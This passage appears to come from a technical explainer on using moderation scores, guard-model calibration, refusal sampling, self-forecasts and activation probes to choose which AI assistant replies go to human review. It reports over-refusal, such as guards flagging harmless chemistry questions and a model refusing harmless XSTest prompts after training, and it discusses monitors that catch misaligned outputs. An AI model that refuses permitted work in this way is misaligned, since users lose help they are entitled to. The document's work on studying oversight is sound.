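$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos_{\text{harm}} - \cos_{\text{safe}}}{0.2}\right)$$

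where $\sigma$ is the function used for temperature scaling earlier. A similarity of 0.6 to the harmful point and 0.4 to the safe one gives 0.73. The actual model uses four harmful points and two safe ones.

### Scores from moderation services

OpenAI's moderation service returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category, such as harassment or violence. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests uses for the results, such as filtering content or sending a request for review. An operator can also get scores for the prompt and the reply in the same call that generates the reply. The model still generates the reply as usual, so OpenAI tells developers to check the scores before showing it to anyone.

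These scores measure the model's confidence that a text breaks OpenAI's own policy, not how severe the violation is. A forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes a warning in OpenAI's documentation against interpreting the scores as probabilities.

The service also returns a yes-or-no flag, and the threshold for that flag need not be 0.5. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user reports that the service flagged an image for violence with a score of 0.35. An operator who doesn't know the provider's threshold can't compute the distance to it, but can choose a threshold and measure the distance to that instead.

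Google's filters for cloud customers return separate scores for probability and severity. Open-weight guard models let the operator read token probabilities directly, so most published evidence on calibration concerns these models.

### Calibration of earlier guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. They left out commercial services because those services' scores aren't simply probabilities. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Aegis-Guard-Permissive's confidence was less extreme, but still above 90% more often than at lower levels.

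Average expected calibration error (ECE) was high even for the best models. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ranged from 4.4% on a set of plainly unsafe prompts to 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

WildGuard's result on adversarial prompts, which people or software wrote to get past safeguards, is more striking. It had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags:

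$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe texts flagged, $FP$ the number of safe texts flagged and $FN$ the number of unsafe texts missed. Liu and colleagues cite the result as a sign that a guard can classify well and still be unreliable. However, overconfidence can't explain most of the ECE. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. At least 21 points would have to come from underconfidence on correct verdicts, unless the F1 and ECE figures come from different calculations.

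A guard's calibration also depends on which model wrote the text. On replies to adversarial prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% when the replies came from a Qwen model and 37.3% when they came from Koala, an older open model. If the retailer replaces the model behind its assistant, it should test the guard again, even though the guard hasn't changed.

Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling often reduced ECE only slightly when they fitted the temperature on one dataset and applied it to others. They also tried contextual calibration, which requires no labels. It divides each probability by the one the guard gives for an empty input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a guard gives an empty message 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", and gives a customer's message 0.75 and 0.25. The corrected probability of "unsafe" is

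$$\frac{0.25/0.1}{0.25/0.1 + 0.75/0.9} = 0.75$$

Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change the verdict. It lowered average ECE on prompts for most of the guard models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

### Saturated scores and strict thresholds

When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, distance does little to identify doubtful verdicts. As with tied confidence scores, no threshold can separate acceptable replies from forbidden ones that get the same score.

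This matters most to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how many unsafe texts a classifier catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of safe ones. They trained Llama 3 8B to classify prompts and responses, and tested it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning usually raised accuracy across their models, but at the 1% limit, the Llama classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

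Suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 daily replies break a policy. At the 1% limit, each version would flag about 99 acceptable replies. The version without reasoning would catch 40 of the 100 breaches, and the version with reasoning would catch 14. Both queues would fit within the team's 200 reviews.

When a moderation classifier writes out its reasoning first, its verdict token is almost certain to agree with the conclusion already reached, as with other answers that follow written reasoning. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned, so the model wrongly flagged the prompt with high confidence.

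Asking the guard to state its confidence didn't solve the problem. For QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, token probabilities caught an average of 30.6% of unsafe texts at the 1% limit without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Stated confidence caught 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. On three of the nine test sets, stated confidence caught none in either mode, probably because so many texts received the same few confidence values.

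Reasoning sometimes helps at strict thresholds. In a test on questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B with reasoning caught 70.6% of the answers that the supplied documents didn't support, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. Averaging the two scores raised the detection rate to 79.2%. An operator who can run the model both ways could test the same average on policy breaches.

Na found even more extreme scores in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that reasons about text and images. 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, and at the 1% limit it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it catches). Running it again wouldn't help much, because sampling new reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Its confidence and volatility are therefore of little use to an operator.

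ResponseGuard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when Na set aside the least confident half of the cases. It was slightly better than GuardReasoner on responses, with an average F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, but worse on prompts, at 75.9 against 78.7. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about 10 seconds for GuardReasoner. Na developed ResponseGuard and compared its scores with those of only one reasoning guard, so the result needs independent testing.

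### Newer guards and unfamiliar policies

Newer guards aren't necessarily better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 12 existing guards and one of their own, LLaDA-Guard. These are some of their results, averaged over several datasets:

| Guard | ECE | F1 (out of 100) | Harmless prompts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 78.1 | 94.8% |
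| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 75.8 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 84.8 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 82.8 | 80.2% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 35.7 | 98.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 84.9 | 87.9% |

The last column covers prompts that only look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. ShieldGemma let nearly all of them through, but its low F1 suggests this was mainly because it flagged very little.

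Llama Guard 4 had a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3 and a much worse average log loss, the measure used in training, at 1.69 against 0.47. A guard that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, so Llama Guard 4 must have made some errors with near certainty. These errors are far from the boundary, so a reviewer who looks only near the boundary will miss them.

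Comparing these ECE figures with those from 2024, which look worse, would be a mistake. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, is 19.8% in the study by Liu and colleagues and 8.0% in the one by Lek and colleagues. Differences in method could explain such a large gap for the same guard on a dataset of the same name.

LLaDA-Guard gets its score in an unusual way. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can predict them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe:

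$$p = \sigma\bigl(\log P(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})\bigr)$$

Every hidden word contributes to LLaDA-Guard's score, so one alarming phrase should have less influence. When prompts were revealed a little at a time, its score rose more smoothly, while the scores of several other guards jumped.

A guard may also score the customer's words instead of the assistant's. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard flagged the same replies 42 percentage points more often, and WildGuard 31 points. Flag rates barely changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses. If an angry customer threatens the retailer's staff and the assistant answers politely, some guards may therefore flag the polite answer as a policy violation.

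A low score can also mean that a guard's policy doesn't cover the breach. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose models on about 200 texts from each of several datasets. All four guards had fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average of 33%, and on average they were better calibrated. But ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful texts and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed most of the harms in a dataset that covers more types. None of these guards is likely to have a category for unauthorised discounts, so the retailer can't treat a score near 0 as evidence that a reply follows its own rules.

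### False alarms on expert questions

Moderation classifiers have particular difficulty with harmless texts on sensitive subjects. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples that models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false positives on ordinary science questions: 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in the graduate-level GPQA.

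An overall false-alarm rate can therefore hide a group of users whom the classifier often blocks. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, because larger versions generally had fewer false alarms on both sets at the same level of robustness. The figures come from an early version, and Anthropic's later classifiers may do better. The retailer could have a similar but smaller problem if it sells drain cleaner or kitchen knives. It could check by measuring the false-alarm rate for each product line.

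### Disagreement near the line

People also disagree about where the boundary is. Suppose the assistant writes, "You might get something off if you ask in store." Some of the retailer's reviewers would call this an offer of a discount and others wouldn't. If 60% of all possible reviewers would call it a breach, a majority vote of three would do so only 65% of the time:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

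A different panel of labelers could easily give the opposite label to a reply near the policy boundary. Even an ideal classifier would therefore appear to make many mistakes there, and an operator can't fix that by adjusting the classifier's scores.

How a developer handles such disagreement affects the distances that the guard learns. If the developer trains it on every reviewer's label, the log loss for this reply is lowest at a score of 0.6, close to a threshold of 0.5. If the developer trains it only on the view of the 60% majority, the target is 1, and the guard learns to score the reply near 1 even though reviewers disagreed about it. The percentage labels in Bielik Guard, the Polish classifier, preserve the split among reviewers.

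Published tests often leave out the most disputed cases. Hu dropped every text rated 3 from one dataset with human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Lek and colleagues kept only the harmless prompts from their set of unsafe-looking ones and removed those labelled controversial. These choices give cleaner labels but remove many of the texts whose distance to the boundary an operator would most want to know.

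Customer-service rules may be harder to label than general safety rules. When Hu had two language models relabel 150 texts, their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa. The judges of support conversations in the study by Laskar and colleagues agreed less with each other, at 0.524. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the retailer shouldn't assume that its reviewers will agree as well as safety labels suggest. It can have two people label the same few hundred replies and check whether their disagreements cluster around particular classifier scores.

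### When the policy changes

A policy change moves the boundary without changing any text. Suppose the retailer forbids all discounts, and its guard gives "I can take 10% off for the late delivery" a score of 0.97. If the retailer then allows discounts of up to 10% for late deliveries, the reply becomes acceptable, but the guard will still score it at 0.97 until someone retrains it on new labels. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because an offer of 50% off might have the same score.

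An operator who puts the policy in a general-purpose model's prompt can change the rules at once, without retraining. However, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that rewording the policy can also move the boundary. Hu used a coarser test, checking whether a rewording changed which error a model made more often, false alarms or misses. The more common error stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed it in four of the 12.

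General-purpose models also start with very different boundaries. Given the same instruction, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo still had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models in Hu's main ranking, so good calibration doesn't show that a model's boundary is where the operator wants it.

After any change to the policy or its wording, the retailer could rescore a fixed set of labelled replies. The set should include pairs on either side of the new line, such as offers of 10% and 11%. Hosted services need the same check when the provider updates its model.

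### Breaches that build up over a conversation

Some breaches only appear across several replies. Suppose the retailer caps the total discount on an order at 10%. In its second reply, the assistant gives a customer 5% off for joining the newsletter, and in its sixth, it gives them 10% off for a late delivery. Each discount is allowed, but together they exceed the cap. A guard that scores one reply at a time can't detect this.

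Giving the guard the whole conversation lets it compare the two offers, but a long input can make it less accurate. Lek and colleagues placed the decisive words at different points in prompts padded with harmless text, and several guards did much worse when those words came early in a long prompt. The retailer could test for this by adding ordinary exchanges to conversations after a known breach. For a rule about totals, it would be simpler to have software add up the discounts on the order.

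Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 9.6% of acceptable ten-reply conversations. Na tested ResponseGuard after every sentence of an answer, with a threshold of 0.5. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. An operator who checks a conversation as it grows should therefore measure false alarms per conversation as well as per reply.

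## Distance to a policy boundary as read from the model's own behaviour

Besides scoring a text with a separate moderation classifier, an operator can estimate how close a request is to the point where the assistant itself starts refusing. The operator can send the same request several times and count the refusals, ask the model to predict whether it will refuse, or read a score from the model's activations. Each method estimates distance to the model's own refusal boundary, which may be far from the boundary in the written policy.

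### Refusal rates over repeated samples

Suppose the retailer forbids its assistant to write product reviews for customers who haven't used the product, and a customer wants a five-star review of a kettle that arrives tomorrow. The operator sends the request $n$ times and computes

$$r(x) = \frac{\text{refusals}}{n}, \qquad \text{distance} = |r(x) - 0.5|$$

Seven refusals in ten give a refusal rate of 0.7 and a distance of 0.2. A request that the assistant always refuses or always answers has the maximum distance, 0.5. Ten samples give only a rough estimate because they can easily miss a response the assistant gives occasionally.

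Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's refusals change when the same request is repeated. He gave four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with five runs at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. When only the five runs at a single temperature were counted, the average share was 7.8% at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at 1.

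Some of those changes come from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 wrote identical text in all five runs at temperature zero, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. How partial answers are counted matters more. On average, 24.9% of requests had changing labels when partial answers had their own label, 17.8% when they counted as full answers, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. The retailer's operator would have to make the same choice for a reply that declines to write the review but offers a list of the kettle's best features.

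Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of those about copyrighted text were unstable, with fewer than 16 matching labels in 20 runs, while none of those about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that the models have learned a clear rule for self-harm but not for copyright. Larsen also found that requests with more full answers were less stable, and concludes that models waver on borderline requests. But part of that correlation is automatic. The models refused most requests every time, so a request with any full answers usually had mixed labels.

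A single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority label from ten runs matched it 97.8% of the time. These figures overstate the reliability of small samples, because the sampled runs are also among the 20 used for comparison.

Newer and larger models also give mixed results when a prompt is repeated. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on prompts from public test sets. Whenever a model refused a prompt outside the most harmful group, Jordan sampled four more replies. This covered about 4,500 combinations of model and prompt, of which 399 (9 to 144 per model) produced both refusals and other replies. The screening would have missed many unstable prompts, because Jordan didn't resample a prompt if the model answered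 it the first time. A prompt with a 20% refusal rate had a one-in-five chance of being resampled.

An operator with access to token probabilities can estimate the refusal rate without repeated sampling. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list, $S$, of refusal openings such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able":

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x)$$

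If those two openings have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and the rest of the list has almost none, the refusal probability is about 0.6. A fixed list misses refusals that start differently, and it can count ordinary answers as refusals. For example, the list includes "No,", which might begin a correct answer telling a customer that the shop doesn't gift-wrap kettles.

Both estimates apply to one wording of a request. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found unstable refusals in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o when prompts varied, and recommends testing a neighbourhood of related prompts. Instructions about the form of the answer also affect refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), older open models tended to refuse more often when the prompt didn't force them to answer, and Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the time with such prompts on a task about judging offensiveness. The retailer's operator could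 average the refusal rate over ten wordings of the review request, and should test them with the assistant's real instructions.

### The model's forecast of its own refusals

Asking a model to forecast whether it will refuse a request takes one short reply instead of ten full ones. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil tested how accurate these forecasts are. Each model read a request and stated whether it would refuse, how confident it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and how harmful it considered the request. The model then answered the same request in a new conversation that didn't include the forecast, and Gondil compared the two. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

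The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from plainly safe to plainly harmful. Each also had two paraphrases, making 900 forecasts per model. Gondil grouped the requests by how often the model actually refused them:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all forecasts | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
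| ECE | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| Accuracy, requests refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy, requests refused 20–40% of the time | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy, requests refused 60–80% of the time | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy, requests refused 80–100% of the time | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Share of forecasts with top confidence | 65.2% | 85.4% | 87.0% | 79.1% |
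| Accuracy of forecasts with top confidence | 96.4% | 98.3% | 89.8% | 76.3% |

Llama forecast far too many refusals. It was right about nearly all the requests it went on to refuse, but wrong about almost a third of those it consistently answered. It also had the fewest requests that it sometimes answered and sometimes refused, 18 compared with 75 for GPT-5.2. Gondil attributes the low number to Llama's tendency to forecast refusals, but that can't be right, because the requests were grouped only by what the model did.

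Accuracy near the boundary fell to between 56% and 79%. Gondil interprets the drop as a loss of insight, but accepts that variable behaviour is harder to predict. The study's design makes a drop very likely, because a request counts as a boundary case if the model refused one or two of its three wordings. A model that makes the same forecast for all three can therefore be right about at most two, or 67%. GPT-5.2 scored 66% and 69%, close to that limit. The Claude models scored between 75% and 79%, so they must sometimes have correctly forecast different results for different wordings.

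The study also found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and Gondil concludes that true ambiguity is rare. But each request had three wordings with one response to each, so the rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The single exception, at 50%, presumably had a different number of usable responses. If a model has a 50% chance of refusing each wording, the measured rate will be 1/3 or 2/3 three-quarters of the time and 0 or 1 otherwise. Showing whether such requests are rare would take many more responses per request.

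GPT-5.2 reported top confidence in 87% of its forecasts, including 80% of the wrong ones. Checking the remaining 13% would therefore find only a fifth of the errors, and about 83% of the forecasts checked would be right. Confidence was more useful for Sonnet 4.5, where checking the 15% of forecasts below top confidence would find about two-thirds of the errors. Llama's less confident forecasts were right more often than its most confident ones, about 94% of the time compared with 76%.

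Gondil didn't check whether an outsider could predict a model's refusals as well as the model itself. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.3% at level 3, the intended borderline, and 57% at level 4. If a model always refuses level 5 requests and always answers levels 1 and 2, someone who predicts refusal for levels 4 and 5 and an answer for the rest would be right about 93% of the time. Sonnet 4 predicted its own behaviour about as accurately, and GPT-5.2 and Llama did worse. The comparison is rough because Gondil doesn't specify which models the two refusal rates describe. Still, a model could do well on this test just by recognising harmful requests, without any special knowledge of itself.

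The results also depend on how the operator defines a refusal. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, because many of its responses declined one part of a request and helped with another. Llama's accuracy hardly changed.

### Scores read from activations

Operators who run an open-weight model can look for its line in its activations. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts that it refused, did the same for harmful prompts that it answered, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, $v$, that points towards refusal. To score a new prompt, they take the cosine between its activations, $h$, and this direction in each of the model's $L$ layers, and average over the layers:

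$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos\bigl(h^l(x), v^l\bigr)$$

Kwon and colleagues set the threshold at 0 and use only the sign of the score. An operator could also use the score's distance from the threshold, as with a guard model's score.

For Qwen2.5 7B, the sign of the score correctly classified 92.0% of a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Accuracy fell to 83.9% with a threshold of 0.1 and to 44.1% with a threshold of −0.1. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but the researchers' figures imply that more than 90% of these prompts scored between −0.1 and 0.2. A distance of 0.1 is therefore large for this model, though it might be small for another. When the researchers used a single layer instead of the average across layers, a threshold of 0 flagged nearly every prompt, including harmless ones.

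If the distance is a useful risk signal, prompts that a model handles wrongly should lie closer to the threshold. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages common on the web, such as English and German, but only 43.9% in rare ones, such as Swahili and Amharic. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations, then pushed the activations towards refusal if the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and away from refusal otherwise.

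For the rare languages, they measured the average distance between the classifier's score and its threshold:

| Model | Harmful, refused only after the push | Harmful, still answered | Harmless, refused only after the push | Harmless, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 |

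For all three models, the harmful prompts that still got an answer were closer to the threshold, on average, than those the push corrected. Harmless prompts that the model now wrongly refused were also closer, on average, than those it still answered. The gap for Llama's harmful prompts is small, and averages don't show how many errors an operator would find by reviewing the prompts nearest the threshold. The threshold comes from a classifier trained on labelled prompts, so it isn't quite the model's own boundary. The researchers also measured the errors after changing the model's behaviour.

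Nearness to the threshold can't explain every error either. The classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the harmful prompts that Qwen answered, 50.3% of those Llama answered and 6.3% of those Gemma answered. In those cases, the model answered even though its activations showed that the prompt was harmful.

A high refusal score may also reflect a lack of knowledge rather than closeness to a policy boundary. According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction in a model's activations. A customer's question about the wattage of a kettle that isn't in the catalogue might therefore get a high refusal score, even though no policy forbids it.

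### The model's line and the policy's line

None of these methods uses the retailer's policy. Suppose the assistant writes the fake kettle review in ten runs out of ten, confidently forecasts that it will do so, and has an activation score far on the answering side of the threshold. All three methods place the request far from the boundary, even though every reply breaks the policy. The opposite error can occur if the assistant always refuses to help a customer who has used the kettle for a month turn their notes into a review, which the policy allows.

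Where a model starts refusing can be unrelated to where the policy boundary lies. Before Aziz and colleagues intervened, Qwen2.5 7B refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, so a low refusal rate in that language is not evidence that a request is acceptable.

Measuring the gap requires requests with known positions relative to the policy, ideally in matched pairs that differ only in what the rule is about. For the retailer, one request in a pair could ask for a review based on the customer's own experience and the other for a review of the same kettle before it arrives. The operator then compares the refusal rates on the two sides. The difference between them is known as Youden's $J$:

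$$J = r_{\text{forbidden}} - r_{\text{permitted}}$$

It is 1 if the model refuses everything forbidden and nothing else, and 0 if it refuses both sides equally often.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) applied this kind of test to a rule that forbids political persuasion but permits factual questions about politics. Before training, and with no instructions about the rule, Qwen3-8B refused only 9.5% of the forbidden requests. Training it on examples of refusals raised that figure to 84.8%, but it also raised refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, from 2% to 74%. Testing only forbidden requests would have missed this second increase.

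They then used 1,539 matched pairs that they had kept out of training to compare two other versions of the model. One had trained on refusals alone, and the other had also seen permitted requests from close to the line:

| | Refusals only | With permitted requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Permitted requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| $J$ | 0.59 | 0.84 |

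The second version has a much higher $J$, but it isn't better for everyone. Over the 1,539 pairs, the number of wrongly refused requests fell from about 507 to 64, while the number of forbidden requests that got an answer rose from about 125 to 189. If a forbidden answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the change does more harm than good on these pairs. The retailer gets far more permitted requests than forbidden ones, which favours the second version. The evidence covers one topic, and another model judged what counted as a refusal.

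A model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of how well it distinguishes requests by risk. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 matched sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set involved the same kind of task but differed in the biological risk of the target. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best, with a $J$ of 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Three models failed to refuse a separate set of requests that the researchers thought every model should refuse.

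Some of the refusals may not come from the models. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the route of access rather than the model's weights. A refusal rate measured through a provider's interface may therefore reflect a filter as well as the model, and the provider can change either.

The risk levels in RefusalBench also aren't a policy. A model that helps with a request at the highest level isn't necessarily making a mistake, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. $J$ is useful to the retailer only if the pairs come from the retailer's own rules.

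## Combining the signals and setting a threshold for review

Harmful outputs are usually rare, so even a good signal flags mostly acceptable ones. Suppose the retailer's assistant sends 100,000 replies in ten days, and 0.5% of them, or 500, are harmful. Suppose a signal flags 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the acceptable ones. That gives 450 correct flags and 4,975 false alarms, so only about 8% of the 5,425 flagged replies are harmful.

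The team can read 2,000 replies in ten days. If it picks them at random from the flagged replies, it will find about 166 harmful ones, compared with 10 if it picks from all replies. Even if it picks from the flagged replies, two-thirds of the harmful replies will go unread.

### Requiring two signals to agree

An operator can shorten the queue by reviewing a reply only when a second signal also flags it. How well this works depends on how much the two signals overlap. The table assumes the two signals are equally good. In the overlapping case, the second signal flags 95% of the harmful replies and 80% of the acceptable replies that the first one flagged.

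| Replies sent to review | Harmful | Acceptable | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first signal | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| Flagged by both, independent signals | 405 | 249 | 62% |
| Flagged by both, overlapping signals | 428 | 3,980 | 10% |
| Flagged by either, independent signals | 495 | 9,701 | 5% |
| Flagged by either, overlapping signals | 473 | 5,970 | 7% |

Two signals are independent here if, among harmful replies, a flag from one doesn't make a flag from the other more likely, and the same holds among acceptable replies. In that case, the team could read the whole queue of 654 replies and would find 81% of the harmful ones. If the signals overlap, the queue is still more than twice what the team can read.

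The odds that a reply flagged by both signals is harmful show why:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{both})}{P(\text{acceptable}\mid\text{both})} = \frac{0.005}{0.995}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}\times\frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 0.107$$

The first signal multiplies the odds by 18. The second would do the same if it were independent of the first, but here it multiplies them by only 1.19. A second signal can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still add almost nothing to the first.

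### Why confidence and volatility overlap

Token probabilities and agreement between samples often measure the same thing. If a model assigns a total probability of 0.7 to all wordings of the answer "30 days", about seven in ten samples will contain that answer. Agreement is then a noisy estimate of that total, which the token probabilities already determine.

Confidence and volatility both tend to miss errors the model makes consistently, such as stating an outdated return window. Both also raise false alarms on open-ended requests, such as one for a gift idea, because each of the many good answers has a low probability.

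Token-probability confidence and volatility can diverge when a model reasons before answering, because each run may assign a probability near 1 to a different answer. Volatility is the better signal in that case, and requiring low confidence as well before sending an output to review would miss most of the errors that volatility detects.

Stated confidence may overlap less with agreement, but there is little direct evidence of how much combining them helps an operator. In the small test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence ranked answers much better than agreement did. Chegini and colleagues improved detection by averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning, but both scores were token probabilities. *CENTRY*, a paper on estimating AI risk (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), mentions a protocol by Hua and colleagues that combines several monitors to detect as many misaligned outputs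 as possible within an average budget.

An operator can measure the overlap directly. If reviewers have labelled 200 false alarms from the first signal, the operator can count how many the second signal also flags. If the share is 80%, that estimate is accurate to within about six percentage points. The same check on the first signal's correct flags shows how many harmful replies the stricter rule would no longer catch.

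Confidence and policy proximity need a different rule because they detect different failures. If the assistant confidently offers a forbidden discount, a guard model may flag the reply while confidence and volatility both look safe. A rule that required both confidence and policy proximity to flag a reply would let this one through. It makes more sense to review a reply if signals for either wrong answers or policy breaches flag it, and to require agreement only between signals for the same kind of failure.

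### When a review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a reply is wrong or breaks a policy, $L$ the harm if it does, $c$ the cost of a review and $r$ the share of bad replies that a reviewer notices and fixes. Sending the reply without review costs $pL$ on average. Reviewing it costs $c + (1-r)pL$, because some bad replies get past the reviewer. Review is cheaper when

$$r\,p\,L > c$$

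If reviewers fix every bad reply, the operator should review a reply whenever its output risk, $pL$, exceeds the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs \$2. The reply about opening hours from the first section had an output risk of 40 cents, so the operator should send it without review. The reply that might invent a refund right had an output risk of about \$16, so it should go to a reviewer, even though it was only a tenth as likely to be wrong.

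Under this rule, a queue of mostly false alarms may still be worth reading. If 8% of flagged replies are harmful, reviewing one at random is worth the cost when a harmful reply would do more than about \$24 of damage. If the team can read only 200 replies a day, the operator should rank replies by output risk and review the top 200.

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose the assistant reports 95% confidence in a reply that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost \$20. The operator estimates the output risk at \$1 and skips the \$2 review, although the real risk is \$4.

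Miscalibration can also reverse the order of a queue:

| | True chance of error | Chance implied by the signal | Harm | True output risk | Estimated output risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1% | 0.1% | \$800 | \$8 | \$0.80 |
| Reply B | 40% | 20% | \$10 | \$4 | \$2 |

The team would read B first, although A has twice the output risk. The signal's AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because the signal correctly ranks B as more likely to be wrong.

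### Conformal calibration

An operator who doesn't trust a signal's values as probabilities can set a threshold directly from labelled cases. Conformal calibration is a way to do this with a guarantee. Suppose the retailer wants to miss at most 10% of bad replies:

1. It collects a random sample of 99 bad replies.
2. It computes the risk score of each one and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
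3. It uses the tenth-lowest score as its threshold and reviews every new reply that scores at least that high.

If the next bad reply comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the scores are sorted together. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest ten, so the chance of missing it is at most 10%.

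The guarantee holds even with a poor signal, but the review queue gets longer. If ten of the 99 bad replies were confident, consistent errors with risk scores as low as most good replies, the threshold would be so low that the team would have to review nearly every reply.

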